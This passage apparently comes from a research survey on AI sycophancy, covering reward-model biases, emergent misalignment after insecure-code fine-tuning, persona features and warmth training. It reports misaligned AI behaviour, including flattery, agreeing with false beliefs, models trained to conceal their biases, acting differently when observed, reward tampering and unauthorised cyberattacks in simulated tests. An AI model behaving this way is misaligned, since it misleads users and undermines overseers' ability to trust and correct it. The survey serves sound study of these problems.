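The 52 biases are inventions, but real reward models have some equally strange tastes. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for them in Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. A language model looked at replies and their scores and guessed which features the reward model liked. Other models then rewrote replies to add one feature and change as little else as possible. The strength of a bias toward feature A is the average change in score:

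R(A) = average of [score with A − score without A]

A feature counted as a bias if R(A) was above zero and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, preferred the version without it. The search repeatedly kept the most promising features and tried variations on them. It covered 20 topics and ended with 17 candidates, ten of which passed a final test on new prompts.

The oddest finding was that Skywork often scores replies higher when they have extra spaces between the words. When users asked about events that never happened, adding specific false details also raised the score by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred those replies only about 16% of the time. Both preferences would fit among the 52.

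The search found less flattery than one might expect. One of the 17 candidates was telling a believer in a conspiracy theory that their vigilance shows responsible scepticism, which is a fair example of social sycophancy. But the search found no candidates in the topics of feedback on the user's own writing, emotional support, or users with a firm misconception. Perhaps Skywork has no such bias there. Or the judge may share its biases, which the search would miss because it discards any feature the judge also favours. Wang and colleagues say they have probably not found every bias.

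In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, three of them from the Skywork family, and found persistent problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy. They reduced several biases, such as the one against expressions of uncertainty, by removing a single direction from the reward model's activations. This did not work well for sycophancy, which they class among the biases that depend on context and are hard to separate from other properties. Each of the 52 invented biases, by contrast, is a rule that fits in one sentence, so a model organism trained on such rules may make sycophancy look simpler than it is.

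Wang and colleagues warn that an assistant may never learn some of these reward-model biases, because it rarely or never writes the kind of text that would earn the reward. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does. None of the ordinary replies they checked had triple spaces between words, but 33% of the replies to conspiracy believers already praised the user's vigilance. This may be why ordinary training produces flattering assistants more often than assistants with strange spacing.

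### Constructed models beside GPT-4o

No constructed model resembles the April update to GPT-4o in every respect. AuditBench's flattery models also please users, and about as constantly, but each has a single planted behaviour. The reward-model sycophant has dozens of behaviours that share one aim, but that aim is to please reward models rather than users. Both kinds of model were also trained to be secretive, and OpenAI has not described any such training for GPT-4o. In the table, "unmeasured" means that nobody has published figures.

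| | Reward-model sycophant | AuditBench flattery, deference and emotional-bond models | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is pleased | Reward models, as the fictional documents describe them; users often are not | The user, though the emotional-bond model is after attachment | The user, at least in the short term |
| Trigger | Any reply where a known bias could apply | Nearly every reply for flattery and bonding; a user's error for deference | Many kinds of conversation; rates for each kind unmeasured |
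| Breadth | 47 trained biases, five held-out ones and new ones from news articles | One planted behaviour per model; spread to other sycophantic traits unmeasured | Flattery, validation and encouragement of rash acts; agreement with factual errors unmeasured |
| Tone | No common tone in the list of biases; overall tone unmeasured | Flattering or intimate by design; other changes of tone unmeasured | Over-the-top, according to staff and users; size of the change unmeasured |
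| Concealment | Trained; 3% of replies to hostile questioning discuss the biases | Trained; confessions at about 1–2% after KTO, averaged over all 14 behaviours | No known training to conceal; willingness to admit it unmeasured |
| Cause | Known: documents, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Known: example conversations or documents | OpenAI blames user feedback, probably with other changes; separate contributions unmeasured |

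## Can narrow training change a model's whole persona?

AuditBench's flattery models did roughly what their makers had trained them to do. By contrast, early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes and accidentally produced a model that also suggested ways to kill people. They called the effect *emergent misalignment*, meaning broadly bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It is the best-known evidence that a little training on one task can change a model's general character, which makes it important to the persona view of sycophancy.

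### The insecure-code experiment

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for code, such as a function that copies a file, each followed by a reply with a security flaw. Nothing in the data marked the code as insecure, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the model also gave malicious answers to about 20% of a small set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of their husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

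On a larger set of questions, the model gave misaligned answers only 5.9% of the time. Smaller models were less affected, and GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code.

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with several others. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls that used code. Quanta Magazine describes the control that used jailbroken models, meaning models fine-tuned not to refuse harmful requests.

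| Fine-tuning data | Did the user want the flawed or harmful reply? | Malicious answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code without a warning | No | About 20% on the selected questions |
| Secure code for the same requests | The reply had no flaw | No broad misalignment |
| The same insecure code, requested for a legitimate purpose | Yes | No broad misalignment |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Yes | Much rarer than after insecure code |

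The comparison with jailbroken models suggests that the insecure-code model had not simply stopped refusing harmful requests. For example, it refused to give the researchers a recipe for napalm.

The most informative control used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example to teach a security class. Both models learned to write the same flawed functions, but only the one trained without these requests became malicious, so the code alone can't explain the difference. Marks, Lindsey and Olah's persona selection model can explain it by what the training data implies about whoever wrote the code. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, but giving a teacher the flawed examples they asked for is just helpful.

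The result of that control can depend on how the questions are worded. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. But when they worded the questions like the training prompts, mentioning the preparation of class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. With GPT-4o, only 0.3% were.

### The "toxic persona" feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations, which they could access because they worked at OpenAI.

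They first checked whether the effect was specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, maths and car maintenance. For each question it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one field made it broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice told them to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

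Wang and colleagues then compared the model before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features. They had trained it on GPT-4o's activations over pre-training text, because they expected the relevant concepts to form at that stage. The comparison, which they call *model diffing*, went as follows:

1. They ran both versions of the model on 44 test questions and measured how much each feature's average activation had risen.
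2. They kept the 1,000 features that looked most interesting by this measure.
3. They steered the model with each feature by replacing the activation h at every token with h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α is the strength. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it.
4. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly without making more than 10% of answers incoherent, and read the texts that activated them.

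The strongest of the ten features responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives examples from a Nazi war criminal, a villain from fan fiction and a misogynist. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers. Weakening it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model, though this worked less well on the model trained on bad legal advice. They could separate every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one by the rise in this feature alone.

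Several of the final ten features seem to represent characters. These include the toxic persona and features for sarcastic advice, satire and sarcasm in fiction. Others, such as one for first-person narrative, are harder to read as characters. This resemblance to characters is more telling than the features' effect on misalignment, which is unsurprising because the researchers selected them for it.

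Some evidence also came from the models' own reasoning. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before answering, to give wrong answers. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned being "AntiGPT" or having a "bad boy persona".

But no single feature explained all the bad behaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening the satire feature produced factual errors. Different training sets also raised different mixtures of features. If sycophancy works similarly, flattery and agreement with false claims could come from different personas, even if both are persona shifts.

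### What happens to the helpful assistant

A persona shift might also weaken the old character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Many of the features that could re-align the model related to answering questions or giving advice.

The feature whose activation fell most was strongly active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, like the reward-model sycophant's bias features. The texts that activated it most were explanatory and reminded the researchers of ChatGPT's default tone. Restoring the feature reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with incoherence also below 1%.

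Many of these features had little effect when the researchers suppressed them in the original GPT-4o. OpenAI concluded that the toxic features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it. It also speculated that adopting any new persona involves suppressing the default one.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text that matched the features responsible and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports the idea that the characters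 come from pre-training.

The change may also affect how a model plays characters other than the assistant. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had four models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o gave 19% of its answers at the extremes of the scale before fine-tuning and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same person.

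They then examined the geometry of these personas in one of the models, Qwen3-235B, by recording its activations for 1,000 persona descriptions. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the activations effectively vary along:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along direction i. The ratio would be 10 if the personas varied equally along ten directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lay along one. It was lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, most clearly in the model's final layers. Costa and Vicente conclude that the model's whole set of personas had become cruder.

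If they are right, it is too simple to say that the assistant turned into a villain. But ordinary fine-tuning caused much of the change. Training on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers, to 48%, and across the four models it reduced consistency by 60%, compared with 75% for insecure code.

### Why the general lesson might be easier to learn

Training on insecure code produced broader misalignment, although a model that wrote insecure code and was otherwise unchanged would have fitted the training data well. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. Wang and colleagues reached a related conclusion from reinforcement learning experiments, in which rewarding wrong answers produced broad misalignment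 even though a score carries much less information than a written example. They suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts two explanations for why narrow training can have broad effects. On the *inference* account, bad replies serve as evidence about their author, and training updates the model's representation of that author, which the model uses everywhere. On the *accumulation* account, training changes whatever parts of the model help with the narrow task, and some of those parts happen to affect other behaviour too. The inference account is close to the persona view.

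To test them, Nadaf looked for a representation of the speaker in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same replies twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The replies were identical, so any difference in the activations had to come from who was supposed to be speaking. He found the main directions of difference in each of four unrelated domains. The four sets of directions overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.00078 for random directions.

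Nadaf then removed these shared directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions had no effect. When Nadaf added the shared directions to the untouched model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

This is good evidence that broad misalignment depends on something the model had already learned. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have learned that behaviour without the broad misalignment. Nadaf also used only one model, and it did not reproduce the original contrast between insecure code and the same code for teaching, because the teaching version produced at least as many misaligned answers.

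*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the general lesson is always easier to learn. Models mastered the narrow task before misalignment appeared, whereas one would expect them to learn an easier lesson first. Only two of the 12 open models became consistently misaligned, and stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping more than 90% of task performance.

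### Is it really a change of character?

If narrow training changed a model's whole persona, the change should appear in all of the assistant's answers. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data. They defined distance as 1 − cos(θ), where θ is the angle between the original model's activation for the prompt and its average activation for the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models' answers tended to be less evil the further a prompt lay from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73.

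Li and colleagues then ran a comparison with models they had simply instructed to be evil. The average correlation was only −0.08, and they concluded that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. However, the correlation was −0.66 in one of the four instructed models and +0.69 in another, so models that play an evil character on request don't behave in one consistent way either.

Their other results are harder to explain with the persona view. Changing the format of the training data, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by about half on average, although the content stayed the same. They also tried removing a "misalignment direction" from the activations of a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the direction they had found in that model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction they had found in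 an insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%. If both models had acquired the same evil character, removing either direction should have helped.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip. The misaligned behaviour went beyond poisoning recipes but depended on a narrow cue, so it partly fits both the narrow-behaviour view and the persona view.

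The misaligned persona may not be consistent even when it appears. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice nearly always chose the misaligned AI. The models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice always chose the aligned one, even though they gave many harmful answers.

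A defender of the persona view could reply that a deceitful character would also claim to be good. That is possible, but then a model's self-description couldn't test the view, because either answer would count as evidence for a persona. The reply also fits poorly with Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model, whose self-rating for alignment was only 40 out of 100.

### Recovery with good examples

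If one persona causes many bad behaviours, a single correction should weaken them all. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they fine-tuned it on correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned.

The corrected model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that the health advice mainly suppressed the broader misalignment without fully reversing the original training. If so, a developer could correct an assistant's general character and still have to remove the habit that changed it.

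Other researchers have also found that many kinds of good data can reverse misalignment. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), most of the benign datasets left three open models with little misalignment, regardless of which data had caused it. The speed of recovery is less certain. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a model recover from training on risky financial advice after 40 good examples. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

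Recovery can also be incomplete in ways that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues gave an insecure-code model 10,000 examples of good conversation, which made its answers to normal questions almost entirely safe. When they asked for answers in a coding template, misalignment was about ten times more common, though still only 0.41%. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a more serious case, summarised in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). Standard alignment training made their model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model acts on a user's behalf.

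### Does the same thing happen with flattery?

These experiments show that narrow training can change GPT-4o's general behaviour, partly through features that resemble characters. That makes a persona shift a plausible explanation for the effects of the April update, which changed the same family of models. User feedback also covered far more subjects than any of these training sets. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains increased broad misalignment by more than the sum of the separate effects. If the same is true of flattery, mild encouragement from users on many subjects could change the assistant's character considerably.

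OpenAI suggests predicting how training will generalise by asking, "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on". A charming flatterer and a patient expert who explains things clearly would both do well at earning thumbs-up ratings, so training on those ratings might give a model some traits of each.

The analogy between emergent misalignment and GPT-4o's sycophancy is weakest on reward. Nobody rewarded the insecure-code model for suggesting poisoned muffins, and ordinary reward training would have penalised it, so the harmful advice must have come from the training on insecure code. But ChatGPT's users may have rewarded flattery directly, which makes the breadth of GPT-4o's sycophancy much weaker evidence of a change in persona than the breadth of emergent misalignment.

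Reward could also make a real change of persona hard to detect. Betley and colleagues trained their model only on code, so nothing in the training stopped its behaviour from changing in other areas. A company trains its assistant on many kinds of conversation at once. If the assistant developed a flattering persona with some unpopular traits, training might remove those traits and keep the popular ones. Its sycophancy would then look like a set of separately rewarded habits, even though it began as a change of persona.

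Rewarded behaviour can spread. MacDiarmid and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat for reward. The misalignment disappeared when they trained the model on documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and bad behaviour in general. But *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a large model that behaved differently after training on 80 environments with exploitable rewards. It launched unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its reward in simulated tests, yet it stayed aligned when there was no clear grader. In this respect it was more like the reward-model sycophant than a broadly misaligned model. An assistant trained on user ratings might similarly learn to seek approval without acquiring a flatterer's other traits.

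Flattery may also reveal less about a model's character than sabotage does. Giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user suggests malice, but several quite different characters would praise the sourdough plan.

Finally, a flatterer is much closer than a villain to the assistant that companies are trying to build. One of the features that became less active during OpenAI's bad-advice training responds to supportive advice and encouragement from peers, and restoring it helped to re-align the model. Encouragement may therefore be part of the default assistant, and sycophancy an exaggeration of it. If so, strengthening the assistant's usual features might not fix sycophancy and could make it worse. This is speculative, because the experiment tested misalignment and not sycophancy.

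The insecure-code controls suggest a way to test the analogy. Researchers could train one model to answer ordinary requests for feedback with effusive praise, and another to give the same replies to people who ask for a pep talk. If only the first model also became more willing to agree with false claims, the praise alone could not explain the change. That result would suggest that the model had learned something about the kind of assistant that gives such praise to people who want an honest opinion.

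## Does training one sycophantic trait bring the others with it?

Researchers have trained models to agree with users, to sound warm or to play an openly sycophantic character, and then tested them on things the training examples did not cover. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with effusive feedback and pep talks. On the persona view, a model that learns to agree with a user's politics should also become more likely to call his sourdough plan brilliant. If it has learned only to match opinions, its review of the plan should not change.

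### Training a model to agree

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to agree in order to study why some models behave better when they seem to be under observation. Many safety researchers read this behaviour as scheming. Baek and colleagues proposed that the models may instead be giving AI researchers the interesting results they hope for. If so, a more sycophantic model should be more alert to signs that a researcher is testing it.

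They fine-tuned four open-weight models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, on three subsets of a sycophancy dataset from the research group EleutherAI. In a typical item, an invented user describes their background and opinions, then asks a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or research on language processing. The sycophantic answer is the one this user would choose. The dataset gives only the answer, so they used GPT-5-mini to write the rest of each reply.

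Measuring alertness took some ingenuity. The researchers first trained each model on invented documents claiming that language models add type hints to Python code (notes on what kind of data a function handles) only when AI researchers are evaluating them. Each model then answered 100 programming questions. Half came with a paragraph in the style of a research paper, full of jargon and citations, and half with a plainly written one. The score is high if the model adds type hints after the research-style paragraphs and leaves them out after the others:

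F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of replies with type hints that followed a research-style paragraph, and R is the share of research-style paragraphs that led to type hints.

Scores tended to rise after the sycophancy training. The rise was statistically significant in Qwen3-30B (p = 0.012), GPT-OSS-120B (p = 0.016) and Qwen3-235B (p = 0.037), but not in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.089).

The opinion-matching data teaches a model to work out who is writing and adjust its answer, and the type-hint test measures the same skill. The apparent spread of a trait from political opinions to Python code could therefore be that one skill carrying over, without the model acquiring any other sycophantic trait.

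Baek and colleagues also looked for the broad misalignment that training on insecure code can produce. They asked the models open-ended questions about wishes and power, tested whether they would lie about facts, made harmful requests, and ran TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. Misalignment rose by less than five percentage points on all of these measures. This is compatible with the persona view, since a sycophantic character need not be malicious. The TruthfulQA result fits that view slightly less well, because a character who had become careless with the truth should have done noticeably worse even when the user expressed no opinion.

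The experiment did not measure praise, warmth or validation, so it can't show whether training a model to agree with users also increases them. Each training item pairs a user's stated views with a multiple-choice question, and a model could score perfectly by learning a rule for that format. Even if someone had checked for praise and found no change, a defender of the persona view could reasonably have attributed the result to the narrow training format.

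### Training a sycophantic character

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained flattery and agreement together. They argue that fine-tuning can give a model a lasting disposition, or "character", that shapes its replies on other subjects.

Su and colleagues took 6,000 user questions in each of three fields: health, careers and car maintenance. They had GPT-5 answer them as a sycophantic assistant, under instructions to show "excessive flattery and servile agreement", then as an evil assistant and as one that confidently makes things up. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on one character in one field at a time, then asked the models questions from the other fields.

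GPT-4.1-mini judged how strongly each reply showed the character, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged over the scores the judge might have given, weighting each score s by its probability pₛ:

TES = Σ s·pₛ / Σ pₛ

In both models, the sycophantic and fabricating characters carried over to fields outside their training, while the evil character carried over more weakly. This is evidence against sycophancy being a reflex tied to one subject, such as health.

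It doesn't show which traits spread together, though, because the training data included every trait from the start. In one example, a user asks whether ankle pain after cold showers could mean poor circulation. The reply calls the observation "incredibly perceptive", praises the user's diagnostic intuition, endorses the suspicion, and then sensibly suggests seeing a professional. The judge's instructions also combined agreement, praise and validation into a single score, so a model that carried only the compliments over from health questions to car maintenance questions could have scored very well.

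In a second experiment, Su and colleagues paired 500 questions that began with a trigger, such as an unusual word, with in-character replies, and paired the same questions without the trigger with ordinary replies. The trained models showed the character when the trigger was present and stayed near their original level when it was absent. So the first result was broad partly because the training data lacked counterexamples, and a company's training data might contain many.

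The closest thing to an untrained trait that the researchers tested was help with harmful requests. They embedded 100 malicious instructions in prompts written to suit each character. The sycophantic prompt told the model that its highest priority was to validate everything the user said. With that prompt, the original models never gave usable harmful help, but after sycophantic training, Llama gave it 56% of the time and Qwen 45%.

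A servile character might well do that, but models trained to make things up did it more often (72% and 81% of the time with their own matching prompt), and a character that makes things up has no particular reason to be obedient. The trained models were compared only with the original models, so some of the rise may come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless.

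### Training a model to sound warm

Tone is a better starting point because a researcher can change it while trying to keep the facts the same. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

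Human ratings and an automatic measure confirmed the change of tone. The automatic measure is how much more probable a reply is under a small language model after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said".

The researchers then tested the models on medical questions, general knowledge, TruthfulQA and prompts that invited them to promote conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm models got more wrong on every test, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The researchers also repeated the questions with a sentence or two added, such as a remark about the user's mood or a wrong guess at the answer.

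| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

This is the clearest case of training on one trait affecting another. These models became about 40% more likely to accept false beliefs, although nobody trained them to.

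However, the warm models' error rate was about seven points higher even when the user expressed no belief, so only about a third of the 11-point gap is extra agreement with the user. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different regressions. A flatterer has no reason to get a trivia question wrong when the user has no opinion about it. Of the characters who might praise the sourdough plan, the warm models therefore most resemble the sincere enthusiast with poor judgment.

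The effect of sadness suggests something similar. The gap widened when users were sad and narrowed when they admired the model, which is more like trying to comfort people than trying to win favour, though that reading is speculative. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the link comes from human writing, in which warm people often soften hard truths and tell white lies. A model that learns to write like a warm person may pick up these habits. This is close to the inference account of emergent misalignment, except that the persona is kind rather than malicious.

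A less interesting explanation for part of this result is that the training data probably already included some social sycophancy. The researchers made replies warmer by adding "validating language" as well as empathy and an informal style. A rewritten reply that began by telling the sourdough man his thinking made complete sense would teach validation even if every fact after it were correct. The experiment shows this sycophancy spreading to factual agreement, but it can't show that a friendly tone alone would have had the same effect.

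### Was the warmth to blame?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran a control. They trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from three points above the original models' to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

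Other checks also suggested that warmth caused the effect. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99. Their scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

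However, a cold style is not neutral, as Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training set from ShareGPT with 15,870 conversations and trained one version of each model on the warm rewrites and another on ChatGPT's original replies. Averaged over three models and over TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, which both research groups used in some form, scores fell by 5.9 points after warm training and 6.3 after training on the original replies. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual tests.

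Their evidence on sycophancy itself is thin because the three models had almost no room to get worse. Before training, the models resisted the user's view on only about 4% to 6% of test items. They did so on 3.0% to 4.4% after warm training and on 2.1% to 4.2% after training on the original replies.

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. All the models that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned in these comparisons had about eight billion parameters, and the one model of that size in the earlier work also showed general damage. Shi and colleagues also used nearly ten times as many conversations. In the larger models, cold training did little harm, which suggests that fine-tuning on these conversations isn't harmful in itself. But a terse style may improve accuracy and hide some of the damage. Training GPT-4o or Llama 70B on the unaltered replies would separate the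 effect of style from that of fine-tuning, but neither group did that. Warmth probably causes some of the errors in the larger models, but the 7.4-point figure may overstate its contribution.

Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely. When all the examples had a warm tone, most accuracy scores barely moved, and resistance to the user's views did not fall. But scores on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has expressed elsewhere, fell in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. They trained a second version on the same prompts, with a tone that depended on the subject and was warm in only about a sixth of the examples. Its MASK scores fell by 8 and 6 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third. This suggests that the uniform warmth caused some of the decline, although Shi and colleagues conclude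 that warmth is not to blame. But the second version also included firm replies to users who were seeking agreement, which may explain part of the difference.

The habits a model picks up along with warmth may depend on the users in its training examples. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rewrote conversations so that a warm assistant calmed down disagreeable users. Four models trained on these conversations became warmer and complied less with harmful requests. Nobody has shown that the same method keeps models from agreeing with false beliefs, but that is an obvious thing to test.

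### Agreeable characters on request

If warmth brings agreement because both are traits of a familiar kind of person, models should already associate the two. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested something close to this in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*. They wrote descriptions of 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small open-weight models play each character.

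A 40-item personality questionnaire covering trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy measured each character's agreeableness. The model rated how well each item described the character. It then responded in character to 4,950 prompts in which a user gave an opinion and sought agreement. Agreeing scored 1, partly agreeing 0.5 and disagreeing 0.

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters were significantly more sycophantic. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, so agreeableness accounted for about 75% of the variation between characters. Of the other four models, one agreed with everything whatever character it was playing, and GPT-OSS 20B showed a negative correlation of −0.48.

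This is weaker evidence than a training experiment, despite the high correlation of 0.87. Telling a model to play someone who avoids conflict comes close to telling it to agree. The descriptions also differed in occupation, background and way of speaking, any of which could have affected the answers. Most importantly, a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. The correlation shows that a model can portray agreeable people as going along with others, but not that an assistant trained in one of their habits will acquire the rest.

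More surprisingly, the average character was less sycophantic than the plain assistant in the same nine models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 without a character description and averaged only 0.05 with one. Even a fairly pleasant character usually agreed less than the assistant. This fits the suggestion that sycophancy is an exaggerated part of the default assistant, and it makes general human agreeableness look like a poor model of the problem. However, the prompts covered only opinions, and the scoring relied on keywords, so characters with an unusual way of speaking could have been harder to classify.

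### Removing agreement

If agreement and praise come from one source, removing the agreement might also weaken the praise. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tried this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* by finding the weights (the individual numbers in a model's parameters) that support agreement with false claims and setting them to zero.

They estimated the importance of each weight w from the loss ℓ, which is low when the model finds a given reply probable. Setting w to zero changes the loss by approximately

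Δℓ ≈ −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

They averaged this value for each weight over 512 replies in which the model had given way to a user. A large positive value meant removing the weight should make such replies less likely. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then zeroed the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest values in each model, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both of which have billions of weights.

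The models then agreed with users' errors much less often, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and their general abilities barely changed. But over-positive feedback on users' work and excessive validation of their judgments did not consistently decrease. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that agreement and praise are separable inside models. As with steering, though, a single persona could still produce both.

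The altered models agreed less, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from experts, reference works and software tools, even when the corrections were right. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using only claims from these sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights they found were the same as in the original search.

Current commercial models show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Shapira and colleagues also told models that only an independent grader would see their answers, and the users' false beliefs had about as much influence as before. If the models had been trying to flatter the user, that influence should have disappeared.

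So factual agreement may have less to do with pleasing people than its name implies. The sourdough man's assistant may use his sales figure of two million because it gives too much weight to whatever is in the prompt, and call him a born entrepreneur for some other reason. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, which leave little room for flattery.

### How the goblins spread

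A behaviour can also spread from one setting to all others without bringing a wider persona with it. The best-documented example is the growing tendency of OpenAI's models to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, which OpenAI traces in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

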